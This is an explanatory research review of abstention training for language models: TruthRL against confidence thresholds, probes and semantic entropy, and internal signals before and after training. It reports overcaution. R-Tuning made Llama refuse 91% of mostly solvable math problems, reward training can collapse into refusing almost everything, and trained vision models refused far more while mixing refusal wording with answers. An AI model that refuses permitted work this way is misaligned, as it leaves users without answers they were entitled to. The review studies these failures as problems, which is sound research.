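A model trained to abstain chooses what to withhold clearly better than chance, but so does an ordinary confidence signal. Comparing the two at the same coverage can show whether training adds anything. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, the ternary-reward method of Wei and colleagues, with a confidence threshold on the untrained model. TruthRL usually made fewer mistakes, but it was no better at choosing which answers to withhold. Its advantage over the best threshold came from giving better answers.

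### Splitting risk into two parts

At a fixed coverage, risk can fall only if the model answers more questions correctly or withholds more of the answers that would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects by comparing how the starting model and the trained model handle each question.

Suppose the starting model answers all $N$ questions and gets $W_0$ of them wrong. The trained model answers a share $c$ of them. Among those, it corrects $F$ answers that used to be wrong and breaks $B$ that used to be right. Among the questions it declines, $D$ are ones the starting model got wrong. The number of wrong answers left is

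$$W = W_0 - (F - B) - D.$$

Dividing by the number of questions answered, $cN$, gives the risk:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}, \qquad G_{\text{ans}} = \frac{F-B}{cN}, \qquad G_{\text{dis}} = \frac{D}{(1-c)N}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's risk when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$, the net number of corrected answers per answer given, measures answering ability. $G_{\text{dis}}$, the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong, measures distinguishing ability.

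In an invented example with 100 questions, the starting model gets 40 right and the trained model answers 50.

| Starting model's answer | Now right | Now wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (40) | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong (60) | 6 | 12 | 42 |

The trained model gets 14 of its 50 answers wrong, a risk of 28%. The formula gives the same result. Its starting term is 60%/0.5 = 120%. Subtracting 8% for the net gain in correct answers (4 out of 50) and 84% for the refusals on questions that the starting model got wrong (42 out of 50) leaves 28%. A threshold on the starting model that also placed 42 of its 50 refusals on those questions would leave a risk of 36%, because it can't change any answers. Random withholding would leave 60%.

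Because of the factor $(1-c)/c$, distinguishing ability affects risk much more when a model answers few questions. A change of one percentage point in $G_{\text{dis}}$ changes risk by four points at 20% coverage, but by only about a tenth of a point at 90%.

The split is exact as arithmetic, but it counts a refusal as good or bad according to what the *starting* model would have answered. Suppose the trained model in the example learned ten more answers, so that it could get 50 right, and then gave 40 answers, all correct. If it answered the ten new questions and declined ten that the starting model could already answer, its $G_{\text{dis}}$ would be 83%, while a perfect threshold on the starting model would score 100%, although neither made any errors. $G_{\text{dis}}$ can also be too high, because declining a question the model has just learned to answer counts as a good refusal. Small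 differences in $G_{\text{dis}}$ are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge.

### The confidence signals

The comparison tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered from memory after some step-by-step reasoning. The researchers trained a separate TruthRL model for each of the nine pairs of model and dataset, using 5,000 or 10,000 questions from that dataset. That is far more questions than the original TruthRL training used, so these models had more chance to learn both answers and when to refuse.

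The untrained models needed a confidence score for each answer, and the researchers tried three. The one that takes the least compute is the average log-probability of the words in the final answer. For another, called P(True), the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of "True" as the score.

The third is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested as a way to detect arbitrary errors. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, it sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The method draws several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group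 $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of seven, two and one gives about 0.8, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.3. A model should withhold its answer when the entropy is high. The two-answer check in the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues is a simpler version of the same idea.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, against about 0.69 to 0.70 for three alternatives, including P(True). They also point out that semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, because the entropy is then zero.

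### TruthRL against a threshold

The table shows the share of withheld questions that the starting model had answered wrong. The "random" column shows what that share would be if questions were withheld at random, which is the starting model's overall error rate, calculated from the published risks.

| Model and test | Coverage | Random | Log-probability | P(True) | Semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
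| Qwen2.5, NaturalQuestions | 51% | 67% | 68% | 83% | 88% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 20% | 80% | 79% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 73% | 40% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen3, NaturalQuestions | 50% | 63% | 65% | 79% | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen3, PopQA | 20% | 78% | 76% | 86% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 78% | 33% | 40% | 66% | 84% | 84% |
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 77% | 49% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 78% |
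| Llama, PopQA | 43% | 65% | 70% | 81% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 90% | 19% | 34% | 47% | 72% | 71% |
| **Average** | 56% | 54.9% | 59.5% | 74.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

Log-probability was hardly better than chance on the two Qwen models, and slightly worse than chance on PopQA. The model may have already settled on an answer while reasoning, and so written it down with high probability whether or not it was right. Because this baseline was so weak, testing TruthRL against it alone would have made training appear to greatly improve the model's choice of refusals.

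TruthRL loses its advantage in choosing refusals when compared with semantic entropy, which chose slightly better in six of the nine settings, while TruthRL did in three. TruthRL still had the lower risk in eight of the nine, averaging 26.9% against 31.3%. It had a net gain in right answers in every setting, from 1.2% of the answers it gave (Qwen3 on PopQA) to 9.1% (Llama on PopQA), with an average of 5.07%. Applying the formula to the published figures shows that better answers lowered TruthRL's average risk by about 5 points relative to semantic entropy, while slightly worse refusals raised it by about 0.7.

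Most of that 0.7 comes from Qwen3 on PopQA, the only setting where the threshold did better than TruthRL. Semantic entropy's distinguishing ability was only one point higher there, but at 20% coverage that difference lowered risk by about four points, more than TruthRL's better answers did.

Some choices in the evaluation could have affected the gap. The researchers excluded questions for which any method gave an unusable reply. Most of these replies came from the untrained models, so the comparison slightly favors thresholds. The language model that graded the answers agreed with people on 91% of a sample of 300. Nearly all its mistakes were correct answers that it marked wrong, and these were about equally common for trained and untrained models, so they are unlikely to explain the gap.

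Zhang and colleagues note a similar surprise in 2023 research on image classifiers. Classifiers that learned when to reject an image seemed to do so well, but the gains could come from better classification rather than a better rejection mechanism.

### Was the information already there?

Semantic entropy uses only the untrained model's own answers. If it picks out wrong answers as well as TruthRL does, the untrained model must already have had enough information to choose that well, as the incentive diagnosis predicts. That would count against the TruthRL paper's claim that training improved self-knowledge.

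However, the two methods may have withheld answers to different questions, so the equal averages don't prove that TruthRL learned to use the same information. For instance, TruthRL might have caught some errors that the model makes consistently, which semantic entropy can't detect, and missed some of the arbitrary ones.

The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Here semantic entropy took ten extra answers per question, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) adds that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. A TruthRL model decides whether to abstain within a single reply. P(True) needs only one short extra query, but it was about ten points worse at picking out wrong answers. So one could argue that training did improve self-knowledge in a practical sense, because the model can do in one reply what previously took eleven.

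A fourth signal in the same study weakens that argument. It comes from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal state at the end of that answer. On the untrained models, the probe's average risk at TruthRL's coverage was 31.5%, almost the same as for semantic entropy, and the published risks imply that about 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong. The probe needed only one reply. Fitting it required examples labeled right or wrong, but TruthRL's reward also depends on such labels. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) also found that a model's internal state can predict its semantic entropy before it generates any of the answer.

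The information was therefore present even within a single reply, although the untrained model didn't put it into words. TruthRL most likely taught the models to use that information to decide whether to answer. This is useful to anyone who can't run a probe or generate ten more answers, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to recognize errors that nothing in the original model indicated.

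All of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on short factual questions much like those they trained on. They don't show whether larger models have more or less unused information.

### Training for accuracy and then setting a threshold

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, a developer could train the model only for accuracy, then use a threshold to decide which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call this "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select", or TAPS. TAPS trains the model with the binary reward, which gives no credit for abstaining.

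They compared TAPS with TruthRL and two other methods. One was the version of R-Tuning in which the model adds whether it is sure, with "unsure" counted as an abstention. The other was UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that recalculates the credit for abstaining during training. The table gives average risks, which are comparable only within a row because each row has its own coverage.

| Method setting the coverage | Its own risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Untrained model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
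|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (three versions) | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

With a probe, TAPS had a lower average risk than R-Tuning (by 8.1 points), UCPO (by 9.4) and TruthRL (by 1.5). The margins over R-Tuning and UCPO are less impressive than they look, because a threshold on the untrained model already beat both comfortably. A developer would have done better to use that threshold than to train a model with either method.

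The 1.5-point margin over TruthRL is fragile because it comes entirely from one model. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons. It won all nine on Qwen3-8B, by about 5 points on average, but only eight of the 18 on the other two models, where the methods were roughly even and TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. The comparisons are also not independent, because they reuse the same TAPS models against three versions of TruthRL.

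Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every setting, but it often damaged the model's own confidence signals. The AUROC of log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially for Llama, especially on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, while most changes for the Qwen models were modest. The performance of a probe refitted to the trained model declined much less.

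The damage is clearest when a model answers few questions. At 15% coverage on NaturalQuestions, accuracy training raised Qwen2.5's risk from 20% to 37% when semantic entropy was used to select answers, even though the model could now answer more questions correctly. With the probe, risk fell from 28% to 24%. Semantic entropy probably did worse because accuracy training makes a model repeat the same answer every time, right or wrong, and semantic entropy can't rank answers that all have an entropy of zero.

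This fits the suspicion that rewarding only correct answers weakens signs of uncertainty. It also suggests that they weaken mostly in the model's outputs, since the probe could still find much of the information inside the model. Developers who choose a confidence signal before accuracy training may need to replace it afterward.

### Fixed and adjustable coverage

A threshold also lets a developer change coverage at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the abstention reward increased, when it should have fallen.

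In a finer test of abstention rewards, Qwen2.5 answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. Its coverage dropped abruptly when the reward rose to −0.9, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, describe a flaw in GRPO that could explain this. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of replies, so when a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, abstaining gets the same advantage whether its reward is −0.9 or +0.5. They removed that division, rescaled the rewards and trained models to follow an accuracy target given in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%. Abstention training can therefore avoid fixed coverage, which is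 a weakness of particular training methods.

That control did not clearly improve the model's refusals. At 30 billion parameters, He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence, and withheld RLCR's answers when the stated confidence fell below a threshold. The two methods had similar risk-coverage curves. Weighting all questions equally slightly favored the new method, while weighting all benchmarks equally slightly favored RLCR. But the new method could reach lower coverage than RLCR.

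A developer can also add a threshold to a model that already abstains. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL's Qwen3 still gave. At low coverage, the combination sometimes beat TAPS on NaturalQuestions and PopQA, and the two were about equal on TriviaQA. The threshold can only remove answers, though, because the model produced none for the questions it declined.

### Evidence from other tests

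Results on math problems provide some evidence in favor of abstention training. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models trained to abstain with an RLCR model that abstained when its stated confidence fell below a threshold. Both got about 88.5% of competition problems right when they answered everything. The figures below come from their results for each penalty on wrong answers.

| Penalty | Coverage, threshold | Risk, threshold | Coverage, abstention training | Risk, abstention training |
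|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 7.8% | 94% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 87% | 6.7% | 87% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 45% | 5.7% | 66% | 4.3% |

At almost equal coverage, abstention training reduced risk by only about a point. With a penalty of 10, it did much better than a confidence threshold. Coverage wasn't matched in that case, but the trained model answered more problems and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. The threshold used only stated confidence, not semantic entropy or a probe, and the factual-question results suggest that a stronger signal might have closed some of the gap. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gain came from better answers or better refusals.

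*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) studied refusals that came from instructions, not abstention training, in 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they answered 7–9% of the questions. At the same coverage, the answers P(True) kept were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, but the difference was within the margin of error. With a looser prompt, the models withheld on average about 7 more correct answers per 100 refusals than P(True) did, though that result changed with the grader and with the treatment of answers that differed between prompts.

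Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to abstain. The fine-tuned model chose what to withhold nearly as well as a threshold on the model's own prediction of whether it knew the answer, made before answering. It did worse than a threshold on P(True), which judges an answer already given. So part of a threshold's advantage may come from judging after the model has answered. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, TruthRL's models reasoned before deciding whether to answer, which may have helped them keep up with thresholds.

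A developer has to choose a confidence threshold before seeing the questions, a difficulty that comparisons at matched coverage leave out. Zhang and colleagues set each threshold on the test itself, by counting off the most confident answers. When Moon instead converted P(True) into probabilities using TriviaQA and applied a 75% threshold to PopQA, the models answered 29% of the questions and, on average, scored worse than if they had refused them all.

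## What do models' internal signals show before and after abstention training?

TruthRL seems to have taught models mainly to act on information they already had. Researchers can test this more directly by examining the numbers a model computes while producing a reply. They can check whether some of those numbers differ between known and unknown answers, whether they influence the decision to abstain, and whether training changes them.

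### Probes, features and steering

Each layer of a language model turns every word of the text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Zhang and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier, to choose which answers to withhold. To fit a probe, researchers typically collect hidden states for many questions and find a weighted sum of the numbers that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden states contain information that helps predict whether an answer is right, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies right answers, such as how famous the person asked about is.

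A feature is a pattern in the hidden state that becomes active when the text has a recognizable property, such as mentioning a city. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a set of many thousands. They name each feature based on the texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation.

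Steering tests influence. One common recipe subtracts the average hidden state for questions the model should answer from the average for questions it should decline, and adds the result to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{decline}} - \bar h_{\text{answer}}, \qquad h' = h + m\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The number $m$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $m$ pushes toward answering. If the push changes abstention and random pushes of the same size do not, then the direction can influence the decision. Without the push, the model may still decide in some other way. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own steering experiment in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*.

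### Signals that exist before abstention training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early study of self-knowledge, examined two probabilities that a model estimates. P(True) is the probability that an answer it has already given is correct, and P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that it knows the answer, judged from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK). The models did well, but their estimates were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Because P(IK) required extra training, it could not show how much information a model makes available without that training.

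In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English, and sampled eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as known if at least three quarters of the answers were right. For three of the models, they fitted probes, which don't change the model, to the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The probes separated known facts from those the model never got right, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B.

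Those values are well above the usual range for confidence signals on factual questions, but the test was easier because it left out every fact that a model got right only some of the time. Such facts are the hardest to classify.

Llama's replies reflected the signal poorly. The model expressed uncertainty on 51.5% of the facts it did not know when the question was in Arabic, but on only 5.0% when it was in English. The probe scored 0.95 across both languages combined, so the information was probably present in English too but had little effect on the replies. Separate probe scores for each language would show whether this is right.

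*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) reports a similar mismatch. A model's hidden states could encode the right answer even when the model consistently gave a wrong one. But error detectors trained on one dataset did not work well on others, so there may be several signals of error, each tied to a kind of question.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) suggests how a model might turn such a signal into a refusal. The study used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about names it knew or invent facts about names it didn't know.

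Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a possible mechanism in a Claude model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, summarize it as a refusal circuit that is on by default unless features for known entities suppress it. This suppression can happen by mistake and cause a hallucination. For example, when the Anthropic team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name was evidently familiar enough to turn off the refusal, even though the model lacked the answer.

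Itai and colleagues ran their own steering experiment on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They built 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named something real or invented, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about the nonexistent *Starlight Reverie*. They derived a direction from these pairs and added it in the model's middle layers. The model then declined more questions about both invented and real things, so the increase in abstention did not reflect better judgment. Random directions had no effect.

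They also derived a direction from harmful and harmless requests. It overlapped slightly with the direction for missing knowledge (cosine similarity 0.19, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Even this small overlap could affect whether the model abstains. The model had declined to say who played an invented film character, but when the researchers pushed it away from safety refusals, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

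### Does confidence drive the decision to abstain?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between confidence and abstention on 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice. Each model first had to pick one of four options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to its choice. The models were then given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

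GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, wording or topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text. In a statistical model that included all of these predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other.

Even so, GPT-4o chose which questions to refuse only slightly better than chance. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. If it had abstained on the same number of questions at random, it would have got 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong, so the AUROC of its refusals was only about 0.55. The prompt may partly explain this, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one.

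The team then steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took the steering direction from the difference between 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

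This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option, so the direction partly encodes a preference for abstaining. A follow-up analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers. This is nearly the same finding in other terms, since the model abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability.

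Steering also did little to improve which questions the model refused. From the strongest push toward high confidence to the strongest push toward low confidence, right answers fell by about 30 percentage points and wrong answers by about 29. Withholding as many answers at random would have removed about 32 and 28 points.

A follow-up by Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the decision to abstain from the correctness of the answer. The models first answered a question and rated their confidence. Later, they decided whether to show that answer to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran probed the hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. The probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the answer's correctness with only 0.66. The directions for the decision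 and for correctness were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the model itself decides whether to abstain, while correctness depends on facts outside it. The two were still related, since all the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But the models already had a strong internal signal of whether they would stand by an answer, and that signal was only loosely related to whether the answer was correct. In the models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the probability of the chosen option predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence did. Abstention training could therefore improve refusals just by making the decision depend more on evidence the model already has.

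### Could a probe be measuring fame or difficulty?

A probe for self-knowledge might only detect that a question is obscure. Models know more about famous people than about obscure ones, so a probe could predict whether a model will answer correctly from the subject's fame, without measuring anything specific to that model.

Aijaz and colleagues tested the simplest version of this objection. Page views of a fact's Wikipedia article separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of at most 0.60, and question length did so with at most 0.58. The probes' scores of 0.89 and above therefore depend on much more than page views or length. For the model with the weakest probe, matching the questions by length lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.83.

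Page views are a crude measure of how often a fact appears in training text, though, and another result in the same study supports the objection. For pairs of models from different developers, the facts that both failed to learn made up 75–91% of the facts that at least one failed to learn. Much of this overlap would occur by chance, because the models lacked so many of the facts. For example, two models that each lacked a random 90% of the facts would overlap by about 82%. But the overlap was higher than chance in every pair, so a probe might succeed by recognizing the kind of fact that models generally fail to learn.

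Models overlap much less in what they *do* know (16–61%), which allows a better test. Researchers could take facts that one model knows and another does not, and check whether each model's probe predicts that model's own answers better than the other model's. A probe that measured only how obscure a fact is would make similar predictions for both models and fail. Aijaz and colleagues do not list this test among their controls.

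Kumaran's follow-up offers different evidence against the objection. A probe barely predicted correctness at the end of the question, before Gemma 4 answered (AUROC 0.53), but did better after the answer (0.66). Fame and difficulty are properties of the question, so they cannot easily explain this improvement. In the earlier study, confidence also still predicted GPT-4o's abstentions after the team controlled for difficulty. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled.

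The objection is stronger against studies that contrast real names with invented ones. A model can pass that test by noticing that a name is unfamiliar, which doesn't help when it knows the name but not the fact. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to abstain, then tested it on questions with no proper answer. The model declined 94.5% of those about invented entities but only 67.6% of those that contradicted common sense using familiar concepts. The paper attributes the difference to an illusion of knowledge that familiar subjects create. Anthropic's Karpathy example fits the same explanation.

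### What training could change

Abstention training might sharpen the signal, give the existing signal more control over the reply, or add a general push to refuse. A simple model shows how each would look from outside. Give each question a signal $z$ with an average of 0 when the model's answer would be wrong and $d$ when it would be right, and a normal spread of 1 in both cases. The model abstains when

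$$z + \eta\,\varepsilon < t.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a spread of 1 that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, $\eta$ sets how much the noise affects the decision, and $t$ is the general readiness to refuse. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a perfect probe for the signal has an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, and the shares of questions on which the model abstains are

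$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}\right) \text{ if it would be wrong}, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-d}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}\right) \text{ if it would be right}.$$

Sharpening the signal raises $d$, giving it more control over abstention lowers $\eta$, and a general push toward abstaining raises $t$. In the invented cases below, the model would get half of the questions right if it answered them all. All three trained versions abstain on about 44% of the questions.

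| Case | $d$ | $\eta$ | $t$ | Probe AUROC | Abstains when it would be wrong | Abstains when it would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 3 | −4.05 | 0.76 | 10% | 6% |
| General push to refuse | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.76 | 50% | 38% |
| Same signal gains control | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 63% | 25% |
| Sharper signal, also in control | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 77% | 11% |

Of the three cases, only a sharper signal raises the probe's score. The other two leave it unchanged, so we can distinguish them only by which questions the model refuses. Real training could combine all three and also improve the model's answers.

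Steering is a second way to test whether the old signal gained control over abstention or training added a general push to abstain. If the old signal gained control, steering along its original direction should change abstention more than it did before training. If training added a general push, the hidden states for known and unknown questions should shift by roughly the same amount, and subtracting that shift should restore most of the answers the model stopped giving.

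A probe fitted before abstention training can fail afterward even though the information is still there, because training can move the signal to a new direction. Researchers therefore need to fit a new probe. But after training, the hidden state may also contain the decision to refuse. If the refusals are well chosen, the new probe could predict correctness simply by detecting that decision, which would make the signal seem sharper than it is. Checking the probe separately on the questions the model answers and those it declines would reduce this problem. Researchers also have to force the trained model to answer every question, because its knowledge may have changed and the old correctness labels may no longer apply.

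### What before-and-after studies have found

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with the assistants made from them by post-training, mainly in the Llama and Mistral families. They looked for the direction in the models' internal activations that separates true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and the direction from one version could steer the other. The direction for refusing harmful requests did change. The assistant's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had little effect in the assistant.

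Post-training thus kept an existing truth signal and developed a new way of refusing. This resembles the case in which an existing signal comes to control behavior, but judging a statement in the prompt differs from knowing whether one's own answer will be right, and refusing harmful requests differs from admitting ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues' result is a closer match. They used autoencoders trained on the base model to find the directions for recognized names, yet those directions also affected refusals in the chat version. They concluded that chat training had probably repurposed an existing mechanism.

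Training can also destroy the separation. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took two assistants that could decline questions about unfamiliar things and fine-tuned them on new facts. Before this training, Llama3-8B-Instruct's hidden states for ordinary facts were clearly separate from those for invented people and events. After standard fine-tuning on one set of invented facts, they overlapped completely with those for another invented set that the model had never seen. The model also stopped abstaining. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced in April 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original model responded that it had no information about this, while the fine-tuned version answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy".

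After standard fine-tuning, human judges found that neither model appropriately admitted ignorance on any of a set of unanswerable questions. The team's method, SEAT, freezes most of the model's parameters and penalizes changes in its replies when an invented name replaces the one in a training question. With SEAT, the judges accepted 95–100% of the replies as proper admissions of ignorance, and the hidden states remained separate.

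The signal therefore survived in the same cases as the behavior, which fits the idea that abstention depends on the signal. But the evidence for the signal is only visual. Shen and colleagues plotted the hidden states along a few main axes and did not report how well a new probe would separate them, so the information may have survived outside those axes. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that a refitted probe degraded much less than other confidence signals when they trained models only for accuracy.

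*Purging the Gray Zone* comes closer to abstention training, because it uses a probe on the model before fine-tuning to decide what to teach it. An and colleagues fitted the probe to 10,000 trivia questions and applied it to the rest of the training set. They kept only the quarter of the questions with the most confident probe predictions, then fine-tuned the model to answer those classified as known and to say "I don't know" to those classified as unknown.

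Training on questions the probe was certain about worked better than training on uncertain ones. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B's score for combining helpful answers with well-placed refusals was 77.6 after training on the certain questions and 73.2 after training on the quarter the probe was least certain about. Ordinary R-Tuning scored 75.0, and a stricter version that kept only questions the model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten scored 76.2. Much of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out borderline questions, which a developer can identify without looking inside the model.

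An and colleagues say that their method leads to "sharper knowledge boundaries", but in their main results they don't fit a new probe after training. The model's refusals don't clearly support the claim either. In a test where the model received a document containing the answer, the original model got 71.2% of the questions right and 28.8% wrong. The better of two versions of the new method got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong, and R-Tuning got 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.73 for the new method and 0.72 for R-Tuning. The new method made the model more cautious than R-Tuning did, but hardly any better at choosing which answers to withhold.

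Suresh and colleagues took three models that answer questions about images and trained them on 10,000 examples to refuse when the image doesn't contain the answer. They used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or one of three methods that learn from pairs of better and worse replies (DPO, ORPO and SimPO). The table shows how often the models refused 900 questions that nobody could answer from the image alone.

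| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

The models may have refused more often without becoming better at noticing missing evidence. Up to 33% of the replies from a trained model combined the language of refusal with an attempt to answer, compared with at most about 5% before training. A model that had detected that the image lacked the answer would not be expected to attempt one, so some of the training probably taught only the wording of a refusal. None of the trained models refused to describe an image, so training didn't make them refuse every request. But describing an image is easy, so this result doesn't show whether they had begun to refuse harder questions that they could have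 answered.

The team also found a direction for refusal by comparing questions the untrained models declined with questions they answered. Adding it raised refusals by 1 to 15 percentage points, while random directions did not reliably raise them. But the team tested the direction only in the untrained models, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training strengthened, bypassed or replaced it. Bypassing is plausible because *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) attributes some abstentions to a late override of the output.

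None of these studies used reinforcement learning to reward a model for abstaining. A literature search found no study that fitted the same kind of probe to a model before and after such training and reported how well it separated known from unknown answers each time. So the internal evidence can't yet show whether methods like TruthRL improve the signal or only help the model use it better. This comparison would need little computing power. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that probing a 12-billion-parameter model on all 791,060 facts in both languages would take under an hour on one eight-processor machine.

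## When does rewarding abstention teach a model to refuse almost everything?

Good internal signals don't help users if the model refuses every question. R-Tuning, which trains a model on relabeled examples, made Llama refuse 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, most of which it could solve. Training with a reward can also cause over-refusal, even though refusing everything earns 0 points and answering only above the confidence threshold earns more. Training changes a model through many small adjustments, which may never reach the best policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under certain conditions these adjustments lead a model to refuse almost everything, while its average reward rises toward zero.

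### Why mass refusal looks like progress

Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the confidence threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. In an invented example that resembles the team's experiments, 80% of the training questions are hard and the model gets 25% of them right. The other 20% are easy, and it gets 95% of those right.

| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
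| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 |

If the model starts by answering everything, learning to refuse everything raises its reward by 2.36 points, and the best policy would add only another 0.15. A developer who watched only the reward would see nearly all the possible improvement and might not notice that the model had stopped answering.

The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, as it does here, and the model uses shared parameters for all questions. Che and colleagues show that if training could adjust the probability of answering each question separately, it would push hard questions toward refusal and easy ones toward answers. With shared parameters, training the model to refuse a hard question also makes it more likely to refuse an easy one. Answering a hard question loses about 3.1 points on average, while answering an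 easy one gains only 0.7. There are also four times as many hard questions, so training pushes the model much more strongly toward refusing than toward answering.

### Why the model gets stuck

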